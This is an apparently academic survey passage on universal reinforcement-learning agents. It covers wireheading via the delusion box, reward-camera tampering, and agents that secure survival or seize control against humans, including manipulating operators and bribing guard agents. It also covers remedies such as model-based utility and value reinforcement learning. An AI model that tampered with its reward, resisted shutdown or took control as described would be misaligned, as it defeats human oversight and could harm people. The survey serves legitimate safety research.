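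$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At the start, the box passes everything on unchanged. The agent doesn't know that its actions have two parts and has to discover this by acting.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to assign the box's existence a probability $P$ high enough for their argument to hold. This is a substantial assumption, because AIXI can stop exploring early or have a prior that deters it from experimenting. Their conclusions therefore describe what an agent does once it believes the box exists, but don't establish whether it will ever find the box. They call these conclusions "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can.

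### The reward-maximizing agent

For an agent that maximizes reward, the reward is part of the observation, so it can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if honest play earns the maximum whenever there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

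$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

Given the assumption about exploration, this short derivation amounts to a proof. If honest play earns 0.6 per step, the threshold is about 0.71.

The bound is conservative, and an agent may start using the box much sooner. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.6 per step for cleaning. Programming the box takes two steps without reward, and then the robot receives 1 at every step. If there is no box, the robot loses the two steps and goes back to cleaning. The values below use a discount factor of 0.9.

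| Plan | The box exists | There is no box |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cleaning | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Spend two steps on the box | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The robot tries the box if $P$ is above about 0.35. The designer could try to prevent this by raising the reward for cleaning. At 0.85 per step, the robot keeps cleaning even if it is certain that the box exists. But at a discount factor of 0.99, the two lost steps matter so little that the reward for cleaning would have to exceed 0.98 per step. The more far-sighted the agent, the higher this reward must be.

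The robot is not making an error. Aslanides, who built a gridworld demonstration of the problem, says that wireheading is almost by definition the most rational thing for a reward-maximizing agent to do. The agent can also still observe the world, because it needs to replace only the reward part of its observation.

### The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents

For the goal-seeking agent described earlier, reaching the goal is worth 1, halved for every step of delay. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal takes three steps, and reaching the goal without the box takes ten. Using the box to fake the sequence is worth at least $P \times 2^{-3}$, and reaching the goal without it is worth $2^{-10}$, so the agent uses the box once $P$ is above $1/128$, or about 0.8 percent. The same argument works whenever reaching the goal without the box takes longer, provided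 that the goal depends only on observations.

The prediction-seeking agent receives utility 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Ring and Orseau argue informally that this agent will use the delusion box, without comparing the values of its options as they do for the reward-maximizing and goal-seeking agents. All environments with a delusion box together have more weight than the single true environment, so by the error bound for Solomonoff induction the agent should become convinced that it has a box long before it has learned the rest of its world. If the weights are $2^{-20}$ and $2^{-1000}$, it needs about 20 errors to learn that it has a box and about 1,000 to learn the rest. It then programs the box to output something predictable, such as an endless run of zeros.

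Unlike the reward-maximizing agent, both agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau consider this closer to human drug use than what the reward-maximizing agent does.

### The knowledge-seeking agent

The knowledge-seeking agent in this paper is Orseau's 2011 entropy-seeking agent. It gains little from the box, because the box runs a program the agent wrote. Suppose the agent is unsure whether a lever in the inner environment always shows 0 or always shows 1. Looking at the lever gives it 1 bit of information. If the agent instead programs the box to show 0 regardless of the lever, both hypotheses predict the 0, and the agent learns nothing.

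Ring and Orseau claim less than this example may suggest. They argue that the optimal agent, which plans with full knowledge of its environment, will not *consistently* use the box. They only expect the learning agent to behave similarly. Even if their argument holds, this agent still seeks out noise.

They still conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility function is too specialized, since designers need a way to prevent self-delusion in agents built for many other purposes.

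### Agents that can lose their reward

An agent that has a working delusion box and is certain to survive has nothing more to do. Ring and Orseau therefore let the environment read and overwrite the agent's program, so that the agent can in effect die. They compare agents in this setting with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its original program is intact and 0 otherwise.

Ring and Orseau prove that a reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like the survival agent in one special case, where the environment can replace the agent's program only with a "simpleton" that sets the box to output 0. The optimal agent sets the box to output 1, so it receives a reward of 1 exactly when its program is intact, and the two utility functions coincide. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would come to behave the same way, but they do not prove it.

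The goal-seeking agent may first look for a safe state in which to use its box, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because watching for danger exposes it to observations it may fail to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to stay alive, but survival alone isn't enough, because it still has to learn things. The argument for this last point is informal and concerns a closely related agent that seeks surprise.

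### The display and the camera

The delusion box gives an agent a ready-made way to alter what it observes. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that an advanced agent would look for such an opportunity on its own, because it has to work out what its reward depends on. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

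Their example avoids the problem of measuring the right thing by assuming a magic display that correctly shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Two hypotheses fit the agent's whole history equally well: the reward equals the number on the display (Cohen's "distal model"), or it equals the number the camera sees (the "proximal model").

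1. *Assumption.* A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. *Assumption.* The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. *Assumption.* The agent's prior does not make the display hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. *Assumption.* Testing the two hypotheses costs little.
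5. The agent therefore tests them, for example by putting a sheet of paper with another number on it in front of the camera.
6. The reward matches the paper. This refutes the display hypothesis, and from then on the agent maximizes the number the camera sees.
7. *Assumption.* The agent's available actions include some way to gain lasting control over that number, against human opposition if necessary.
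8. *Assumption.* A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.
9. The agent therefore takes control of its reward and keeps people from interfering.

From the experiment in step 5, the agent correctly learns that the reward depends on the camera. The reward had matched the display only because nothing had come between the display and the camera.

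The last step has the same basis as Ring and Orseau's survival agent. If an agent only taped a 1 to its camera, somebody would soon remove the tape or switch the agent off. Cohen and Hutter add, in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation), that more energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human damages the camera. The agent would therefore compete with people for all usable energy and leave them none to survive on. Wyeth and Hutter cite the argument as a reason to study universal agents with utility functions other than reward.

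### Where the assumptions fail

Cohen names cases in which the argument fails. A chess program would probably violate the assumption about priors, because "I am rewarded for winning at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that describes a planet, a computer and a signal inside it. The program would therefore not test the difference. Cohen expects this protection to disappear for agents whose work requires them to understand computers and cameras anyway. The designer could also try to make the camera hypothesis more complex, for instance by covering the camera during training and pressing a button that tells the agent to disregard the reward. The agent can still believe that the reward equals what the camera sees, except when somebody presses the button. Each exception lengthens the hypothesis, and Cohen would like others to study whether enough of them could rule it out.

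The assumption that a test sacrifices little of the agent's total reward fails when the agent has a short horizon. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, a test takes one step and earns nothing, and controlling the camera would earn 1 at every later step. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent runs the test if it gives the camera hypothesis a probability above 1/6. At 0.99, a probability of about 1.5 percent is enough. An agent that counts only the next reward never runs the test.

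Cohen proposes sealing the agent in a room with its operator, so that the assumption that the agent can gain control no longer holds. The agent can only display text to the operator, and it counts only the rewards it receives before the door opens. It may still flatter or manipulate the operator, but it gains nothing from events outside the room. Cohen also proposes making the agent pessimistic, as described earlier.

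In Cohen's view, using other advanced agents as guards does not help if they also maximize reward. The most capable agent could offer them maximal reward forever in return for letting it proceed, and they would have no reason to refuse.

Cohen regards the assumption about winning contests as fairly clear. Outside critics mainly reject a premise behind the list, that a trained system would try to maximize reward at all. Other researchers accept the danger for agents that do maximize reward and propose changing what the agent maximizes.

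### Judging the future by the agent's present model

Hibbard's reply to the delusion box is the model-based utility function described earlier. The cleaning robot's model predicts that using the box would leave the room dirty, so a utility function that counts clean rooms in the model gives that plan a value of 0. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference between this design and reward maximization with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which provides a life of pleasant illusions. A reward-maximizing agent would enter the machine, but an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not.

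The reply depends on the agent having an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard answers that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler and more serious failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may fatally shoot themselves. Even with an accurate model, the designer has to define utility in terms of it, which Everitt and Hutter warn may be very hard if the model is a neural network.

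*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent may rewrite the function that calculates its reward, or it may feed false inputs to an intact function. An agent that judges every future by its current function has no reason to rewrite that function. It may still have a reason to fake the inputs, as with the delusion box, unless the function scores what the agent believes about the world.

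### Treating reward as evidence

Where nobody can write the utility function, the agent could treat its reward as evidence about a true reward that it never sees. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, show that this is not enough. They work with finite Markov decision processes in which each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward the agent observes:

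$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum.

Without limits on the corruption, no agent can do well in every case. Each environment has a mirror image in which the true reward of every state is $1 - \dot R(s)$, while a different corruption function produces exactly the same observed rewards. An agent cannot tell the two apart. The robot, for example, cannot rule out that the shower is good and the reward for baking cakes is false. Any policy's true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at every step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest possible regret.

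They then make the task much easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, many states have a high true reward, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even so, they construct classes of such environments with $n$ unsafe states in which a Bayesian agent that maximizes expected *true* reward can have a regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step. With ten unsafe states this is 0.9, the same as for an agent that maximizes observed reward. The agent sees a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence from other states that the observed reward is too high.

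The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while in other states. Suppose there are two states, all rewards are 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. If the agent receives a report in each state that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1, it can trust the report, because it could be false only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent that sees a 0 in state 1 and a 1 in state 2 can rule out only that both rewards are false.

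If at most $q$ states are corrupt, an agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states, since most of those observations must be correct. Human evaluations in a secure laboratory could meet this condition, and so could stories that describe many situations. Watching a supervisor's actions often does not meet it, because the supervisor's choices mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

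This result assumes that the agent cannot change which states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if it can, for example by building a delusion box around itself. An agent that carried such a box everywhere could corrupt every report, so the guarantee applies better to faulty sensors than to deliberate tampering.

When no second source is available, they suggest quantilization, an idea from Jessica Taylor. The agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and the easy conditions above hold, the agent's regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

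The experiment used a gridworld with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and up to four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, settled on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, its observed reward averaged 0.92, but its true reward averaged 0.01. The quantilizing agents averaged a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, close to the 0.72 expected from choosing at random among the five tiles. With one goal tile, they averaged at most 0.38. Quantilization therefore works only if good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

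### Forbidding actions that distort the evidence

Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning limits how the agent may alter its own evidence. The agent has a probability distribution $C$ over candidate utility functions and updates it on the rewards it receives. Without this limit, the agent is no better than one that maximizes reward.

A chess example shows how an unconstrained agent can mislead itself about its utility function. The agent can either play on to a neutral position, worth 0 under both candidate utility functions, or lose the game. It gives probability 2/3 to a function that assigns −1 to losing and 1/3 to one that assigns +1. The unconstrained agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1. The agent takes this reward as ruling out the first function, so it becomes certain that losing is worth 1.

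The remedy compares two predictions. Let $B(r \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent will *observe* reward $r$ in state $s$, and $C(r \mid s)$ the probability that the true utility of $s$ is $r$. The agent may take an action only if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ the action might lead to. The rigged loss fails this test, because the agent is certain to observe a 1 but gives only 1/3 to the true utility being 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that under this constraint the value of an action becomes

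$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

in which the observed reward no longer appears. Losing is now worth $-2/3 + 1/3 = -1/3$, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards it actually receives, but it cannot choose an action in order to push its beliefs in a particular direction.

The designer does not have to list the actions that count as tampering, but does need beliefs $B$ and $C$ that agree wherever the sensors are intact. Everitt and Hutter have only partial methods for producing such beliefs. In a toy model with 20 states, two well-chosen honest states were enough to recover $C$ over ten candidate utility functions. The reward-maximizing agent always chose a state that faked the highest reward, while under most settings the constrained agent could choose only honest states. The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one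 reward, so it does not yet apply to an agent like AIXI that plans over a long future. The constraint also removes only the incentive to tamper, so the agent may still delude itself by accident, or somebody else may rig its sensors.

### Do trained systems aim at reward?

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, rejects the assumption that reward is a trained agent's goal. In policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network's parameters, which Turner describes as "chiseling cognition into the agent's network". A network that received reward for cleaning may have acquired just a tendency to clean, and it need not value reward or even represent it. In a later defence of this view, Turner recalls that prominent thinkers in 2022 seemed to assume that reward optimization followed from the definition of reinforcement learning.

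For AIXI it does follow from the definition. The objection therefore limits how far Ring and Orseau's argument extends to trained systems, but does not refute the argument itself.

Evidence that trained systems exploit flaws in their rewards does not settle the question. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself, and notes that demonstrations of it remain limited. In a case that Everitt and colleagues cite, an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon and kept hitting the same targets while losing every race. The score counted the targets correctly, so the agent was not wireheading, and it could have learned to circle without any notion of reward.

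Cohen answers that a system is unlikely to become far better than people at obtaining reward without trying to. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games must learn during play what counts as success, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It can then interfere with that observation, even if no one calls it reward.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people aim for that. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate such a change and prepare the agent for it. This last point does not apply to the methods Turner discusses, which train agents without a model of the world.

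## Self-AIXI: an agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI chooses every action by planning, and it searches the tree of possible futures from scratch after each percept. Practical systems save much of this work by learning. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, searches a limited number of moves ahead and trains a neural network to predict which moves the search will select, so later searches start from a better guess. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea to its limit with Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions just as it predicts its percepts, and plans only one step.

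### Two mixtures and one step of improvement

Self-AIXI uses AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments and adds a second Bayesian mixture, over policies:

$$\zeta(a_t \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h_{<t})\,\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t}).$$

After each action, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight $\omega$ of every policy by the probability that the policy assigned to that action, and divides the result by the probability that $\zeta$ assigned to it. The agent thus learns which policy it is running by observing its own actions.

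Let $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ be the value, under the mixture $\xi$, of taking action $a$ now and then acting as $\zeta$ predicts. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest such value:

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a).$$

Unlike AIXI's formula, which has a maximum at every future step, this one has a maximum only at the present step. It can still lead to far-sighted behaviour because the chosen action is at least as good as the average action that $\zeta$ predicts. The action then becomes part of the history, and $\zeta$ learns to predict the improved choice. Once $\zeta$ predicts an agent that plans one step ahead, planning one more step on top of that prediction amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on.

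### What the convergence theorem assumes

The main theorem compares Self-AIXI with AIXI on the histories that Self-AIXI produces. For every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_{\mu}\bigl[V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h_{<t})\bigr] \to 0.$$

Self-AIXI therefore eventually performs about as well as AIXI, measured under the mixture. It also has AIXI's weaknesses, such as dependence on the prior.

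The first of the proof's two assumptions is that the class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy. Under this assumption, $\zeta$ learns to predict the agent's actions, and the amount $\beta$ that the agent could gain over $\zeta$ by improving one action tends to 0.

The second assumption concerns actions the agent does not take. Call the difference between AIXI's value and the value of acting as $\zeta$ predicts the shortfall. Catt and colleagues call a policy sensible off-policy if the expected shortfall after the worst possible action is at most $1+\alpha$ times the expected shortfall after the agent's own action, for some $\alpha$ with $1+\alpha < 1/\gamma$. The total shortfall is then below

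$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is $10\beta$ for $\alpha = 0$, about $18\beta$ for $\alpha = 0.05$, and $100\beta$ for $\alpha = 0.1$. It soon becomes useless from $\alpha = 0.11$ upward.

A small game, adapted from a counterexample by Kim and Lee, shows what can go wrong. The agent plays it repeatedly. The first move is "safe" or "bold". A safe move pays 0.3 whatever the second move is. After a bold move, going left pays 1 and going right pays 0. The agent knows these rules and is uncertain only about its own policy. Its policy class contains Self-AIXI's own policy and a clumsy one that plays bold half the time and then goes left only 15 percent of the time.

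Self-AIXI always plays safe here. Its own policy never plays bold, so a bold move would refute the hypothesis that the agent is running that policy and leave only the clumsy hypothesis. The agent therefore expects an average reward of 0.15 from a bold move. If it did play bold, it would go left and receive 1, but it never finds this out. At a discount factor of 0.9, the shortfall is about 0.42 after a bold move and 0.30 after a safe one. The ratio is 1.4, above the limit of 1.11, so the second assumption fails although the first holds.

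Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the second assumption except for some exotic classes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that the assumption fails for Solomonoff mixtures, the most important case for a universal agent.

Catt and colleagues make additional assumptions for two further theorems. To show that Self-AIXI matches AIXI's reward in the true environment, they assume that $\xi$ correctly predicts what AIXI would experience there, even though Self-AIXI produced the history. To show that Self-AIXI is self-optimizing, they assume that acting as $\zeta$ predicts is nearly as good as following the policies that learn to be optimal. They have not yet found an interesting class that satisfies both this second assumption and the theorem's other conditions.

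The experiments test a milder form of self-prediction. The baseline is a computable approximation of AIXI that estimates the value of an action by simulating possible futures, with random actions in the later part of each simulation. The self-predicting version replaces those random actions with predictions from a model of the agent's past behaviour. After 10,000 steps, its average reward was 1.08 against the baseline's −1.0 in a maze, 0.5 against −0.29 in a game of locating a tiger behind a door, and 0.24 against 0 on a small grid. The two agents did not differ significantly in poker or rock-paper-scissors. Each result comes from a single run, and both agents still searched through 500 simulations per action. The experiments suggest that a model of oneself reduces the computation needed for planning, but they do not test an agent that plans only one step.

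### An agent inside its own hypothesis class

The first assumption is also hard to satisfy, because the class of policies must contain Self-AIXI's policy, which depends on $\zeta$, which in turn depends on the class. Adding the policy afterwards does not help, since the new member changes $\zeta$ and therefore the policy. The mixture over environments does not have this problem, because if we add $\xi$ to its own class and scale down the other weights, the average is still $\xi$.

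Agents that model one another face the same loop. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Suppose each player has a mixture over a class of policies the other might follow, and plays the best reply to that mixture. If we add the first player's policy to the second player's class, the second player's mixture and best reply change. The new reply may be missing from the first player's class. A solution requires a class that already contains the best replies to mixtures over its own members.

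The computable environments do not form such a class, because an environment that contains a second AIXI is not computable. The grain-of-truth condition therefore fails when two AIXIs interact, and neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. The classical example determines whether a given program halts, but it cannot do so for programs that consult it. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a different kind, the reflective oracle, which can answer questions about programs that use it.

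A reflective oracle takes a program, an input and a number $p$. It answers yes if the program prints 1 on that input with probability above $p$, and no if the probability is below $p$. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

This last rule prevents contradictions. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of printing 1 exceeds 1/2, then prints 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability 1/2, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the rules allow a random answer.

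Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to solve the grain-of-truth problem, and Leike's thesis includes the result. Their hypothesis class consists of the environments that programs with access to a fixed reflective oracle can generate. It contains every computable environment, the Bayesian mixture over the whole class, and environments in which other agents act optimally with respect to such mixtures.

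An agent can use the oracle to choose its best action. Suppose two actions are worth 0.7 and 0.6. We can construct a program that prints 1 with probability $(1 + 0.7 - 0.6)/2 = 0.55$ and ask the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If the answer is yes, the first action is better. If the two actions have the same value, the answer may be random, so the agent's choice may be random too. In matching pennies, this randomness allows both players to settle on showing heads half the time.

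Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so the solution does not go far beyond ordinary computation. In 2025, Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor applied reflective oracles to Self-AIXI and showed how its policy can belong to its own policy class. This satisfies the first assumption of the convergence theorem but leaves the second open.

A reflective oracle has to treat every program as if it printed 0 or 1, even one that loops forever. It can divide the probability of no output between the two answers in any way. In the earlier three-program example, it could assign all of the 1/6 probability of no output to 1. A mixture can still learn any computable environment, but its early predictions are more arbitrary.

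### One mixture over whole universes

Self-AIXI uses only percepts to update its beliefs about environments and only actions to update its beliefs about policies. Its own actions therefore give it no evidence about its environment. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead have a single mixture over universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Every action and percept changes the weights of all the universes.

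This matters when other agents resemble the agent. Suppose two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each receives 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 1 and the other player 0. An agent with separate mixtures assigns the same probability $q$ to the other player cooperating, whatever it does. Its expected reward is $0.6q$ if it cooperates and $0.2 + 0.8q$ if it defects, so it always defects.

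An agent with a mixture over universes may believe that the other player runs a similar program. If it expects the other player's move to match its own with probability 0.8, cooperating has an expected payoff of $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ and defecting has one of $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.36$, so it cooperates. The universal prior gives more weight to universes in which the two agents share a program, because these have shorter descriptions than universes with two unrelated programs.

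This way of choosing, called evidential decision theory, picks the action that would be the best news about the world. Opponents object that the choice does not cause the other player's move, and that defecting earns more whatever that move is. The paper adopts the evidential rule partly because current language models also predict actions and observations in one stream, using ordinary conditional probabilities. Such agents come to play approximate best responses to their own beliefs if they meet the grain-of-truth condition, and the resulting equilibria can include cooperation between copies.

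The mixture over universes also needs a grain of truth, since the true universe includes the agent. Reflective oracles can provide one. The paper also constructs an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This oracle answers questions about the predictions of a universal mixture over programs that can themselves query the oracle. It excludes the probability of programs that never halt instead of assigning it arbitrarily, so it is closer to Solomonoff's original mixture. But all agents that use it must have the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

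The paper also shows that if the agent plans more and more steps ahead as it gets older, it converges without the assumption that it is sensible off-policy. But planning further ahead brings back the growing search that self-prediction was meant to replace.

### AIQI: predicting returns instead of percepts

Kim and Lee remove the model of the environment. Their agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), predicts only how much reward will follow each action. Such methods, called model-free, are common in practical reinforcement learning, but AIQI is the first model-free agent proved to be near-optimal in general environments.

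AIQI predicts the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, which is called the return:

$$R_{t,H} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

AIQI rounds the return down to a multiple of $1/M$, so only $M$ values are possible. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 3$, the rewards 1, 0 and 1 give a return of $0.1 \times (1 + 0.81) = 0.181$, which becomes 0.18 if $M = 100$. A Bayesian mixture of return-predictors assigns a probability to each possible return, given the history and an action. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest expected return, but with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

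The agent receives a percept right after each action, but it doesn't know the return until $H$ steps have passed. If AIQI inserted the return of every past step into its history, the latest ones would be missing. It therefore inserts returns only at every $N$th step, with $N$ at least $H$, and uses $N$ separate predictors in rotation.

Suppose $H = 3$ and $N = 4$. At step 21, the agent uses the predictor that has received the returns of steps 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. The return of step 17 depends on the rewards at steps 17, 18 and 19, which have all arrived. At step 22, the agent uses the next predictor, which has received the returns of steps 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18.

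Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically optimal up to a chosen margin $\varepsilon$. With probability 1, the gap between its value and the best achievable value eventually stays below any number larger than $\varepsilon$. At a discount factor of 0.9, AIQI can achieve a margin of 0.1 by predicting returns over 66 steps with 1,000 possible values, inserting them every 104 steps, and taking one action in a thousand at random. AIQI also comes within the same margin of AIXI's value under the Bayesian mixture. If several AIQI agents interact, each eventually plays an approximate best response to the others.

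The theorem requires a new form of the grain-of-truth condition, in which each predictor's class must contain the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy. Kim and Lee again use reflective oracles to provide such a class.

AIQI never explores less over time, so the margin never shrinks to 0. This exploration also leads AIQI into any trap that is always one action away. The other agents that explore more than AIXI share this danger.

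Unlike AIXI, AIQI cannot learn from a history that another policy produced. In the game of safe and bold moves, suppose the clumsy player has made all the moves so far. Bold openings have yielded an average reward of 0.15 and safe ones 0.3, so AIQI plays safe when it takes over. AIXI models the rules, so it plays bold and then goes left. Kim and Lee use a general version of this game to prove that AIQI is not always self-optimizing, even when the class contains only one environment and the best policy is therefore known.

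They tested a computable version of AIQI against the same approximation of AIXI that Catt and colleagues had used, in rock-paper-scissors, poker and a small grid, with eight runs each. AIQI collected more reward for the same amount of computing time. Because it does not search, it can take many more steps per second, and it ran for 100,000 steps while the AIXI approximation ran for 10,000. The comparison therefore favours AIQI when computing time is limited, but it is weaker evidence about which agent learns more from each step. They also set $N$ equal to $H$, which leaves out the extra steps the proof relies on.

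### Random exploration repairs the proof for Self-AIXI

The method behind AIQI's theorem also works for Self-AIXI. Let $\delta_1(h)$ be what an agent could gain by taking the best next action and then returning to its usual policy, and let $\delta_\infty(h)$ be the gap between its value and the best achievable value. Kim and Lee show that for a suitable action $a'$,

$$\delta_\infty(h) \le \delta_1(h) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_e\bigl[\delta_\infty(h a' e)\bigr].$$

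Applying this inequality to its own last term $L$ times gives

$$\delta_\infty(h) \le \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\gamma^l\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta_1(h_l)\bigr] + \gamma^L,$$

where $h_l$ is the history after $l$ such actions. At a discount factor of 0.9, the last term is below 0.02 after 38 repetitions, so only the one-step gains remain.

These gains must also be small on histories that the agent would not normally produce, which Catt and colleagues needed their second assumption to ensure. Kim and Lee instead have Self-AIXI take a random action with probability $\tau$. Any particular sequence of $l$ actions then has a probability of at least $(\tau/|\mathcal{A}|)^l$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions. If the agent's predictions become accurate on average over its own future, they must also become accurate after these sequences. With two available actions and $\tau = 0.1$, the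 error after a given sequence of two actions can be at most 400 times the average error, which tends to 0.

In the game, Self-AIXI with $\tau = 0.1$ at first plays bold in 5 percent of games, and after a bold move it goes left 95 percent of the time. The mixture $\zeta$ learns this, so the estimated value of a bold move rises to about 0.95 and the agent switches to it. From then on it earns about 0.92 per game, and its average stays below 1 because it continues to make random moves. The proof still assumes that the class of policies contains the modified agent, but no longer assumes anything about the agent's behaviour off its usual path.

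### Do universal agents seek power for its own sake?

According to the usual argument, a reward-maximizing agent seeks resources and influence because they help it obtain reward later. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) use Self-AIXI to argue that universal agents also seek power directly, because they maximize empowerment.

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will observe. As Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains, it is the capacity of the channel from actions $A$ to later observations $O$:

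$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{P(A)} I(A;O).$$

Here $I(A;O)$ is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that the actions carry about the observations. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, while the effects of each action stay fixed. An agent in a room with eight doors to eight different places has an empowerment of 3 bits. In a corridor with one exit, its empowerment is 0 bits because it ends up in the same place whatever it does.

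Hayashi and Takahashi begin with a version of Self-AIXI that has an additional term:

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a\Bigl\{Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a) - \lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}\Bigr\}.$$

They describe this term as a regularizer that pushes the self-model $\zeta$ towards the optimal policy $\pi^*$. They then take an approximation of empowerment that practical systems use, in which a learned model $q$ guesses which actions led to a given outcome. If $q$ is the self-model and the true distribution of actions comes from $\pi^*$, this variational empowerment over $k$ steps splits into two parts:

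$$\mathcal{E}_q = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)\Bigr] + I.$$

They argue that as Self-AIXI learns, its self-model approaches the optimal policy, so the divergence falls to 0 and the variational empowerment rises to its maximum. They conclude that AIXI, as the limit of this process, maximizes empowerment.

Catt and colleagues define the original Self-AIXI by $Q^\zeta_\xi$ alone, without the regularizer, and Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge that this is the case $\lambda = 0$. The regularizer is also hard to interpret. With a positive $\lambda$, it lowers the score of any action that is more probable under $\pi^*$ than under $\zeta$, which pushes the agent away from the optimal policy. For example, if an action has probability 0.9 under $\pi^*$ and 0.5 under $\zeta$, then at $\lambda = 0.1$ it loses 0.06 and the alternative gains 0.16. A negative $\lambda$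 would push the agent towards the optimal policy, and Hayashi and Takahashi's appendix uses both signs.

The next step assumes that the self-model converges to AIXI's policy. Catt and colleagues prove only that the values converge, and Hayashi and Takahashi do not prove that the policies do. Suppose two levers always give the same reward. AIXI may always pull the first while Self-AIXI always pulls the second. Their values are equal at every step, but the divergence between AIXI's policy and the self-model grows without limit as $\zeta$ learns which lever Self-AIXI pulls.

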